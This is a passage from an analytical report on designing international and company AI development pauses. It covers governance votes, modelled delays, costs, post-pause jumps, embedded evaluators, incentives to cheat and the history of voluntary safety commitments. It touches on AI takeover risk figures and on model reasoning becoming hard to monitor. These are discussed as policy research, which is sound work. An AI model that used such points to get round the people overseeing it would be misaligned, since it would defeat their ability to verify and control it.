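National agencies can't end a pause for each other, so an international agreement needs its own way to decide when a pause ends. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect the council to add other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. But they want to limit how many parties have to consent to a change, so that the parties can respond quickly. Most member countries would therefore be bound by limits they had no vote on.

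Under the draft, an emergency change to the training limits lapses unless both governments approve it, but an exception for a particular experiment stands unless one of them vetoes it. If the head of the technical body lowers the limit because of an alarming discovery and China doesn't respond, the old limit returns after thirty days. Developers may then resume the larger runs even though nobody has decided that they are safe.

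Loosening any restriction would get harder as the council grew if every member had a veto. If each member independently had an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, two members would both support it 64% of the time, but five would all support it only 33% of the time. Requiring only a simple majority of the five would raise that to 94%, but three countries could then overrule both the United States and China, and neither is likely to sign on those terms.

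If the council deadlocked, the pause would gradually loosen, because the same cap would allow stronger models each year as training methods improved. A government that wanted looser limits could get them by refusing to lower the cap. The draft could prevent this by making the cap fall automatically each year unless both governments agree to keep it unchanged.

Lifland names the MIRI draft and the AI Futures Project's own *AI 2040: Plan A* as two possible models for an international slowdown deal. He wants the United States to pause before the talks, partly to show China that it is serious. Work would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, the United States would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China by other means.

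Until a deal exists, this condition lets one government decide whether to restart, presumably after advice from its intelligence agencies, and China can influence the decision only through its behaviour. The condition is open to abuse because "seems determined to race" is a judgement about another country's intentions, and American companies that want to resume would have an incentive to encourage that judgement. A drafter could tie the restart to something inspectors or satellites can see, such as a rival training cluster above a stated size, and set a minimum period for talks before anyone may declare that they have failed.

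## How much time each design buys and what it costs

Stopping a training run for a month usually delays dangerous AI by less than a month, because researchers keep working and can make up much of the lost time afterwards. In late 2026, several forecasters tried to calculate how long the delays would be. They relied mostly on one computer model, which the AI Futures Project built to predict how quickly AI will take over AI research.

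### How the AI Futures model makes a forecast

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the version from December 2025, which its builders have since updated. In outline, it works like this:

1. The forecasters start with METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. They extend the trend to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding, and estimate how much "effective compute" that would take. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a company can raise it with more chips or better methods.
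2. They forecast the company's chips and staff, allowing for shortages of chips, money and energy that could slow growth.
3. They add the help that AI gives researchers. Automated coding lets a company try out ideas faster, but the gain levels off because every idea still needs an experiment, and experiments need chips.
4. They add "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better models have better taste, so each experiment achieves more.
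5. They let the process feed on itself. Ideas get harder to find, while AI gets better at finding them. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise progress slows until the company gets more chips.

The forecasters repeat the simulation with different values for the numbers they are unsure of. To test a pause design, they change an input, such as the share of chips that goes to research, and see how much later each milestone arrives.

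Three of the model's milestones matter here. A Superhuman AI Researcher has research taste equal to the best human's and can fully automate AI research. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do nearly all white-collar work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

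The model's builders say only some of its numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. When they replaced their previous model, their median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. One of them trusts the model less on how fast AI improves after coding is fully automated, which is when most pause designs are meant to slow progress.

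### The modelled delays

| Design | Modelled delay | What arrives later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before research use | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
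| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year | The intelligence explosion | Dean and Larsen |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he says the distributions for the 60-to-90-day wait are wide. He also assumes that the company follows the rule the whole time AI is taking over research. Anthropic has called its own 14-day wait an experiment, so the actual delay may be shorter.

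Delaying pretraining gains so little time because research continues. felipecalerof estimates in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training runs use only about 10% of the computing used for AI research and development. Companies can keep using the other 90% to test ideas for the next run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. One likely reason is that it multiplies all past training computation by today's efficiency, as if a new method had improved training runs the company finished years ago. A company has to train a model with the new method before it gains anything.

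Gould and Bostock's 126 days and Lifland's two months would probably be close if they measured the delay to the same milestone. Gould and Bostock measure the delay to superintelligence, which comes later than Lifland's milestone. In Lifland's results, the delay is about as long as the wait when AI research becomes fully automated, and up to about twice the wait by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence is 2.1 times the wait under the 60-day rule and 2.6 times under the 14-day rule.

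Each wait adds to the delay because researchers work at the old model's speed, s₁, instead of the new model's speed, s₂. In a wait of W days, they do work that would have taken W × s₁/s₂ days with the new model, so they lose W × (1 − s₁/s₂) days. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, a 14-day wait delays research by about 4.7 days per model, or 28 days over six models. Häggström got 84 days for six models because he assumed that research stops completely during each wait.

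Over many small improvements, these losses add up to roughly W × ln(S), where S is how many times faster research becomes over the whole period. If AI help eventually makes research eight times as fast as it is at the start, the total is 125 days for a 60-day wait and 29 days for a 14-day wait. That is fairly close to Gould and Bostock's 126 and 37, though the eight was chosen to fit. The formula also gives people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research a good reason to accept a waiting period. If they are right, S stays small and the rule causes almost no delay. Lifland and colleagues make the same point about their nine-month age limit for research models.

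Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. A straight line through their two results suggests that a wait of about six months would give a year's delay, and a nine-month wait about a year and a half. Two points are thin evidence for a line, but the estimate suggests that a drafter who wants a year's delay would need a wait of months, not weeks.

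### Why a cap buys more, and when it stops doing so

A cap on the chips used for capabilities research works differently, because it multiplies the time that all further progress takes. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule holds for cuts, reducing the share of chips used for this research from the 64% in Dean and Larsen's example to 15% would make progress about 2.8 times slower. A company that was seven months from the intelligence explosion would then need about nineteen months, which matches Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year's delay.

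The same cap would gain about two and a half years if the company were eighteen months away when the cap began, but only about five months if it were three months away. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks the median date for superintelligence without a slowdown may be early 2028. On a timeline like that, a legislature that took a year to pass a cap would lose most of the time the cap could have gained.

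Other forecasts leave much more time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) used 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures model's 33, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. METR's later measurements of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic are one of Jurkovic's main reasons for forecasting a much earlier date. The two forecasts differ by years, which is a far bigger uncertainty than the difference between a 14-day wait and a 60-day one.

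The size of the delays also depends on whether AI can speed up its own progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a theory in which capability follows computing, so halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. If that is right, limits on chips would work well, but a waiting period would achieve little because AI help doesn't drive progress.

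A delay of a given length may also be more useful at one stage than another. Lifland and colleagues expect a fixed cap on research computing to cause most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, and an age limit on research models to cause more of its delay later. They prefer the later delay because the risk of going too fast is higher then and stronger models can help with safety research. This is an advantage of an age limit, but a company has to be willing to slow down just when its models have become most valuable.

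Safety research can shorten these delays too. Lifland and colleagues modelled a rule that leaves 5% of computing for capabilities research, and assumed that the safety work would produce as much capabilities progress as another 5%. The effective share in their model is therefore 10%.

### What companies would lose

The cost of a pause depends mostly on whether companies can keep selling the models they already have. According to its securities filing, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The table uses that rate to compare three 60-day rules.

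| Rule | Assumption | Revenue lost in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw every model | All sales stop | $11.1 billion |
| Delay the release of a new model | It would have raised sales by 15% | $1.7 billion |
| Keep a new model out of research | Customers get it on time | None directly |

The 15% is a guess, but delaying a new model would cost as much as withdrawing every model only if the new one would have doubled the company's sales. A company can also recover some of the revenue from a delayed model later, whereas customers who lose a model they built their business around may not come back. If Anthropic withdrew every model for six months, it would lose about $34 billion at the third-quarter rate and still have to pay for most of its chips.

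Idle chips are expensive, though less so than lost sales. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, so a data centre equivalent to 1.5 million H100s would cost about $47 billion. If the chips last five years, leaving them idle wastes about $26 million a day, or $1.5 billion over 60 days. This is probably an overestimate, because newer chips provide the same computing for less money, and an idle data centre uses less electricity.

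Most designs would leave few chips idle. A halt to final training runs would free only about 6% of the chips at a company like the one in Dean and Larsen's example, and other work could use them. Lifland and colleagues' emergency stopgap, which lets companies use chips only to serve customers, could leave many more idle if customers didn't need them all.

A company can earn money from chips that a cap takes away from research. In Dean and Larsen's example, the computing power used to serve customers grows to about two and a half times its previous level. If the company could sell all of it, its revenue would rise unless prices fell by more than 60%. Prices would certainly fall somewhat if every frontier company did this at once. Investors might still object, since they presumably value these companies for their future models as well as this year's sales.

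During a pause, the public would lose whatever good the next models would have done. Suppose a stronger model would lead to a medicine that saves 100,000 lives a year. A four-week delay would then mean about 7,700 deaths that the medicine would have prevented, and a one-year delay would mean 100,000. But a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 80,000. People who take that risk seriously will think a year's delay would easily reduce it by that much, but people who doubt that a delay makes AI any safer won't be persuaded.

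Some ways of slowing AI give up more of these benefits than others. felipecalerof argues that a ban on new data centres would harm customers as much as research, and would also harm specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which is useful to science and carries little risk. A flat tax on AI use would also make harmless assistants more expensive, while doing little about the models inside a laboratory.

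### The lead over open models

A pause also lets followers catch up. If frontier companies stop completely while open-weight developers continue, the lead shrinks by the length of the pause multiplied by the followers' speed relative to their old pace. A six-month pause would erase a six-month lead if the followers kept up their old pace, and would leave three months of it if they slowed to half that pace.

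Followers would probably slow down, because some of their progress comes from the leaders. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A slowdown by the leaders would do much less to hold back a follower that makes its own discoveries, and a follower that copies could start making its own once there was nothing new to copy.

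Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, many of which have public weights. The modelled delay from a 60-to-90-day wait is shorter than that lead. A year's delay from a research cap would use up all of it unless the followers slowed down or joined. Lifland and colleagues illustrate what the lead might be worth with an invented example, in which assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed and at about 40% if they use the available time carefully while staying ahead of China. A 40% risk is still enormous, which helps explain why the AI Futures Project wants an international deal.

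An age limit should also cover open models. Suppose a company may not use its own models until they are nine months old, and open models are six months behind the frontier. Its researchers would then do better with a new open model than with their own. Lifland and colleagues avoid this because their rule covers any AI trained in the past nine months, whoever made it. Drafters should copy that wording.

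An international deal can reduce a country's lead by design. Forethought points out that under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the American share of the world's computing would fall from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, and China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Companies would also have to publish their new methods. If the deal then collapsed, China would be in a much better position to win a race than it is now. Forethought still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of China gaining a decisive advantage.

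### Why progress can jump when a pause ends

During a pause, chips keep improving and companies keep buying them, while unused training methods accumulate. At Epoch AI's growth rate for training computation (5× a year) and an efficiency gain of 3.22× a year, a company could have 2.2 times as much computation and methods 1.8 times as efficient after a six-month halt to large runs. Its first run after the pause could effectively be about four times as large as its last one before, which is the size the old trend would have produced without a pause.

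felipecalerof thinks progress wouldn't return all the way to the old trend. But he argues that a short, early pause could still make things worse, because time is most valuable in what he calls a critical window, when models are strong enough for safety researchers to study the real problems but not yet very dangerous. Suppose that models would normally take twelve months to pass through the window. If a pause ends just before it, and progress then runs at twice the normal speed while companies catch up, they pass through in six. The world gained six months when it didn't know much about the problem and lost six when it did.

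He concludes that a slowdown should begin before the window and last until it ends. Since nobody knows when the window will be, he prefers limits that officials can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. For catastrophic risks, he proposes a hard cap on the computing a company uses for research, a tax on smaller amounts that rises with use, and a separate limit on training runs in case companies evade the first two. The tax will slow companies less over time, because they will pay more as AI becomes more valuable. This makes the slowdown less effective but reduces the jump when it ends.

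This is a good argument against a six-month training pause meant to give alignment researchers more time with strong models. It has less force against a pause meant for building inspection systems or hiring regulators, since that work takes time at any level of capability. Jurkovic wants an aggressive slowdown or a pause within six to twelve months, and anyone who agrees may think the window has already opened.

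The size of the jump depends on what the pause leaves running.

| What the pause does | What piles up | Likely jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stops large training runs only | Chips and training methods | Large |
| Delays research use of each new model | Very little, since training continues | Small |
| Caps research computing | Chips, which serve customers meanwhile | Quick, because a company can move chips back to research |
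| Stops improvements in software but not in hardware | Enormous numbers of chips, and banned methods | Extremely fast |
| Stops growth in hardware but not in software | Very little | Small |

Lifland and colleagues warn that even their stopgap, which forbids all training, would not stop all progress. A company could generate and save a lot of training data before the rule starts, and its engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

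Plan A would stop software progress from about 2030 but let hardware grow. In Forethought's calculation, computing would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If ten times the computing means five times the speed, and the plan failed, an intelligence explosion that began in 2033 would be 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and one that began in 2040 would be about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one, and if any of them could win within a week by cheating, the others would be tempted to cheat first.

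Plan A is meant to prevent this by having the United States and China threaten to destroy each other's data centres if one of them cheats. Forethought doubts that leaders would carry out the threat, because they would lose their own data centres too and would not win the race by doing it.

Forethought leans towards the opposite design, which freezes chips and lets software improve slowly, though it isn't sure which design is safer. Its best argument is that a government can easily add chips later if software proves too dangerous, but will find it very hard to persuade anyone to destroy chips they already have. But better methods are easier to steal than data centres, so secret projects would benefit from this design. Adding computing may also be a safer way to make a model more capable, because a large model can reason in readable text, while a more efficient one might reason in a form that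 people can't follow.

The more dangerous a drafter thinks AI would be without a pause, the less weight they should give to the jump. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. But if the risk was 10%, and limited chips would have prevented an explosion, a deal that let chips pile up and then collapsed could be much worse than no deal. A longer pause is also harder to enforce, because as unused chips and methods accumulate, passing the limit becomes cheaper and a cheater gains more by doing so.

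### Whether a stopped industry would start again

Some people fear the reverse, that AI progress wouldn't resume after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on better chips and rising investment. Chips improve steadily, but investment depends on debt prices and market sentiment, and would be hard to restart once it slowed. wolajacy therefore thinks a pause would probably mean an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

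The slowdown could be severe if investment collapsed. If training computation grew only because chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, matching one year of current growth would take more than four and a half years. Progress would still resume, but much more slowly. A collapse in investment would also greatly reduce the jump described above, because companies that can't raise money won't stockpile chips. The same pause is unlikely to cause both a long slowdown and a sudden jump, so a drafter has to judge which is more likely. A pause of a few months would probably leave the chips and investors in place, but a ten-year halt might not.

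KatjaGrace thinks a later generation can restart AI. That addresses the fear of a permanent pause better than it addresses wolajacy's point about money, because investors can believe that AI will be worth trillions in 2045 and still refuse to pay for a data centre that has to stand idle until then.

Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pretraining delay, which is the closest thing to evidence that investors would stay through a pause. But Anthropic was still selling its models and had named a month for the restart, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a halt that has no end date or takes models off the market.

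The financial risk is therefore another reason to let companies keep selling existing models during a pause. Revenue of $17 billion a quarter can pay for a lot of engineers and data centres while training is on hold. If a pause lasted many years, companies would still need to replace their chips, and chip factories would need orders in the meantime. Demand for existing models could supply those orders, but then the number of chips would grow, and so would the jump if the pause broke down.

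## Checking whether developers can rely on each other's pause

A company that gives up a year of research gains little from a pause if a rival secretly continues. Every signatory will therefore want to know how quickly it would detect cheating, and that depends heavily on which activity the pause covers.

### What each kind of breach leaves behind

A forbidden public release is the easiest breach to catch, because a rival can sign up as a customer and test the model the same day. A developer could instead upgrade an old product without announcing it, but rivals who tested the product with the same questions every week would notice its scores jump. A release to a few partners under confidentiality agreements would stay hidden for longer.

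A large training run is difficult to detect from outside, but an inspector would be hard to fool. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws very roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, and the electricity supplier can see this. But a data centre that serves customers can draw just as much. During training, power use rises and falls as thousands of chips work in step, though operators can smooth this out. Power records can show inspectors where to look, but inspectors then need the chip logs, which record how many chips each job used and for how long. Without an inspector, rivals may learn nothing for months. For example, outsiders heard about Anthropic's unreleased models from August and September only when the company published their scores in late November.

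Internal use looks almost the same from outside as serving customers, since in both cases a chip is running a finished model. The evidence is inside the company, in access logs, audit records and the memories of staff. Rivals can't infer a breach from how fast the company improves, either, because even people with inside access struggle to measure that. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's progress for eleven weeks. METR's best estimate was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Ignoring a 14-day wait would change a company's progress far too little to detect within a range that wide.

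Research leaves the least evidence. A better training method might exist only in a notebook, a few small computing jobs and the memories of three people. Inspectors would most likely discover it if one of those people reported it, or if they later found an unfamiliar method in a large training run.

| Scope | Main evidence | Who could find it | Rough time before a rival hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | The product itself | Anyone | Days |
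| Large training runs | Power use, chip logs, cloud bills | Inspectors, suppliers, staff | Weeks with inspectors, months without |
| Internal use | Access logs, filed hashes, staff reports | Auditors and staff | Months, unless an auditor reads the logs |
| Research | Staff reports, small jobs, unexplained methods | Mostly the researchers themselves | A year or more, perhaps never |

The times are guesses, and better tools could shorten them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the July 2026 statement by AI company employees and recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity to verify AI agreements. That capacity matters most for checking a pause on internal use and research, where a rival has almost no other evidence.

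### What embedded evaluators can see and say

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access, and called this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. The evaluators are to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the processes that train them. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

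In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it can't veto the findings. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

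Six evaluators can't watch thousands of employees, but they can sample job records. If each reads 50 records a day and one job in a thousand breaks the rules, they have about a 95% chance of opening at least one forbidden record within ten working days, though they would still have to recognise it. Being in the building may help as much as the sampling, since a worried employee can talk to an evaluator over lunch.

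METR's first big assessment shows how much the right to redact can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. For this assessment Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

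Readers therefore got METR's main conclusions without most of the evidence for them. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, who runs the company's UK and Ireland business, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence, but that a company can still show it to a parliamentary committee in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

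If a parliamentary committee can't see the evidence, a competitor won't either. But a competitor in a joint pause needs much less than Byrne asked for. It needs to know whether Anthropic kept to the terms, and an evaluator can answer "yes", "no" or "we couldn't tell" without revealing any training methods. The terms should guarantee that the evaluator can publish that answer, whatever else the company removes.

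Evaluators have already shown that they will disagree with their host in public. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which nobody could have learned from the public version alone.

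All of this depends on the host's goodwill. Three days before Amodei's September essay, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. A joint pause agreement should specify which logs evaluators may read, how soon they get them, and what happens if a company refuses.

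The evaluators' independence also needs checking. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't clearly meet that standard, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

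One evaluator could also work for several rivals and compare them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. That protects developers, but it would hinder a scheme like Alaga and Schuett's, where somebody has to know that one company's failed model resembles another's. A small group inside the evaluator would need permission to see information about both models.

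### Why a quiet breach pays

A developer with no scruples would compare what it gains by cheating with what it expects to lose. Let g be the gain from each week of forbidden work, t the number of weeks before anyone stops it, F the penalty, and p the chance that the developer ever has to pay. It keeps its word if

p × F > g × t

Suppose the pause lasts a year, each week of forbidden work is worth $200 million, and the penalty is $2 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about that much for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, although the EU couldn't fine anyone for breaking a voluntary pause. The times and probabilities below are invented, but they follow the ranking above.

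| Activity | Weeks of cheating | Chance of paying | Gain | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1 | 100% | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | Keeps its word |
| Large training run | 4 | 90% | $0.8 billion | $1.8 billion | Keeps its word |
| Internal use | 26 | 50% | $5.2 billion | $1 billion | Cheats |
| Research | 52 | 20% | $10.4 billion | $0.4 billion | Cheats |

The same $2 billion fine is more than enough to deter cheating on the first two activities but would not deter it on the others. Fines alone would have to exceed $10.4 billion to stop cheating on internal use, and $52 billion to stop it on research, which no company is likely to agree to.

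Better monitoring is cheaper. Suppose an auditor reads the internal-use logs every four weeks and has an 80% chance each time of spotting a breach. The cheating would last about five weeks on average and gain the developer $1 billion, so the $2 billion fine would be enough to deter it. If the auditor read the logs just as often but had only a 20% chance each time, the cheating would last about 19 weeks on average and gain $3.8 billion, and the fine would again be too small.

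The weekly gain from cheating will probably rise as AI does more of the research. If it doubled to $400 million, five weeks of cheating would bring in as much as the $2 billion fine, so monitoring that worked at first might fail within months. A company that believes the first developer of superintelligence will win everything might not care about any fine. Only physical controls, such as an auditor holding half the key to a locked model, would work on that company.

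Closer monitoring also produces more false alarms. If five developers are each checked thirteen times a year, and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 73%. If the terms let everyone restart as soon as an auditor reported a breach, the pause would probably end because of a false alarm. The auditor should first investigate in private, for perhaps two weeks, while the other developers continue their pauses.

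Vague resumption conditions cause trouble even when everyone can see that a developer has restarted. For example, if the terms allow training to restart once safeguards are "adequate", a developer could restart ten weeks before its rivals think it should and claim that its safeguards are adequate. If a panel took those ten weeks to decide, the developer might gain $2 billion in the meantime. With perhaps a 30% chance of a $2 billion penalty, its expected penalty would be $0.6 billion, so it would profit by restarting early. If the terms had required written approval first, the panel would only have to check whether the approval existed. It could almost certainly rule against the developer within a week, by which time the developer would have gained $0.2 billion and would face an expected penalty of $1.9 billion.

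Each developer would expect the others to judge their safeguards adequate a little early, and would plan to do so a little earlier itself. The end of a pause is the riskiest time, because one of the main punishments for cheating is that everyone else resumes, and that threat is weak when they are about to resume anyway. Monitoring should therefore get stricter in the last weeks, when signatories will be most tempted to relax it.

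### What happened to earlier promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set required safeguards for each. Anthropic promised that if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the requirements for them, it would pause training until it could. The promise applied whatever other companies did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe.

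Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. Under the new version of its policy, it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own safety policy in April 2025.

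The main test of the promise came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the next level of safeguards. Anthropic applied those safeguards as a precaution and released the model, so it did not have to pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise. The new version of its policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest safeguards are mostly in the second group. Anthropic would still delay development if it had a significant lead and couldn't make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was under control, but only while it kept the lead. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

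This reasoning has some merit, and it is close to the ordinary argument for a coordinated pause. But the new condition will rarely apply, because the leading American companies are so close together. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. In November Amodei gave a different condition, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". That condition depends on the company's beliefs, which outsiders can't inspect.

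Anthropic has paused more since it dropped the promise than it did before. It halted training for several weeks in the summer and is now delaying pretraining. A written promise may therefore be a poor guide to what a company will do, since a company may pause without having promised to or break a promise it made. The history is still discouraging for a rival deciding whether to sign a joint pause, because Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever it liked and no one could penalise it. In the formula, F was therefore little more than embarrassment.

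The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have the same weakness. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. The text makes no exception for a company that is falling behind, so on a plain reading it is stricter than Anthropic's current policy.

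A company can keep the Seoul promise by changing its threshold, because each company sets its own. The promise is voluntary and has no inspector, penalty or end date. As in 2024, a signatory that breaks it risks only its reputation, and the voluntary White House Accord has not changed that.

A joint pause could avoid both failures if no signatory could weaken its own terms alone. Any change could require the other signatories' consent, or take effect only after six months' notice. Six months would give rivals time to respond and remove most of the advantage of leaving suddenly.

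### Whether a pause serves the companies that propose it

The call for a slowdown came from some of the leading AI companies, and a pause that freezes everyone's position favors whoever is ahead. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. OpenAI, by contrast, said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and the history of its scaling policy partly supports that prediction.

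EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, lists other ways the leading developers could benefit. A voluntary slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller rivals from catching up, especially Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The leading developers could also use the time to earn back what they have spent, and blame the pause if their models stopped improving.

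The last suspicion looks wrong, because progress sped up in 2026. The others are harder to dismiss, and a company can have both selfish and sincere reasons for the same proposal. Outsiders can't measure sincerity, so it is more useful to ask whether the terms require the leaders to give anything up.

A halt to public releases alone would set the leader back least, and an age limit on research models would set it back most. A drafter who wants to answer the suspicion should therefore include internal use in the pause, even though it is hard to monitor. Shared restart dates and an audit exemption for small developers, which guard against regulatory capture, would also help.

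The terms could also say that signing gives no protection from future laws, so that a pause can't serve as a substitute for regulation.

Whatever the terms of a pause, antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to police each other directly, so compliance reports should go through a government or an auditor authorised by statute. Developers who never sign will also gain ground on those who do, which gives signatories both a legitimate reason and a convenient excuse to keep the pause short.
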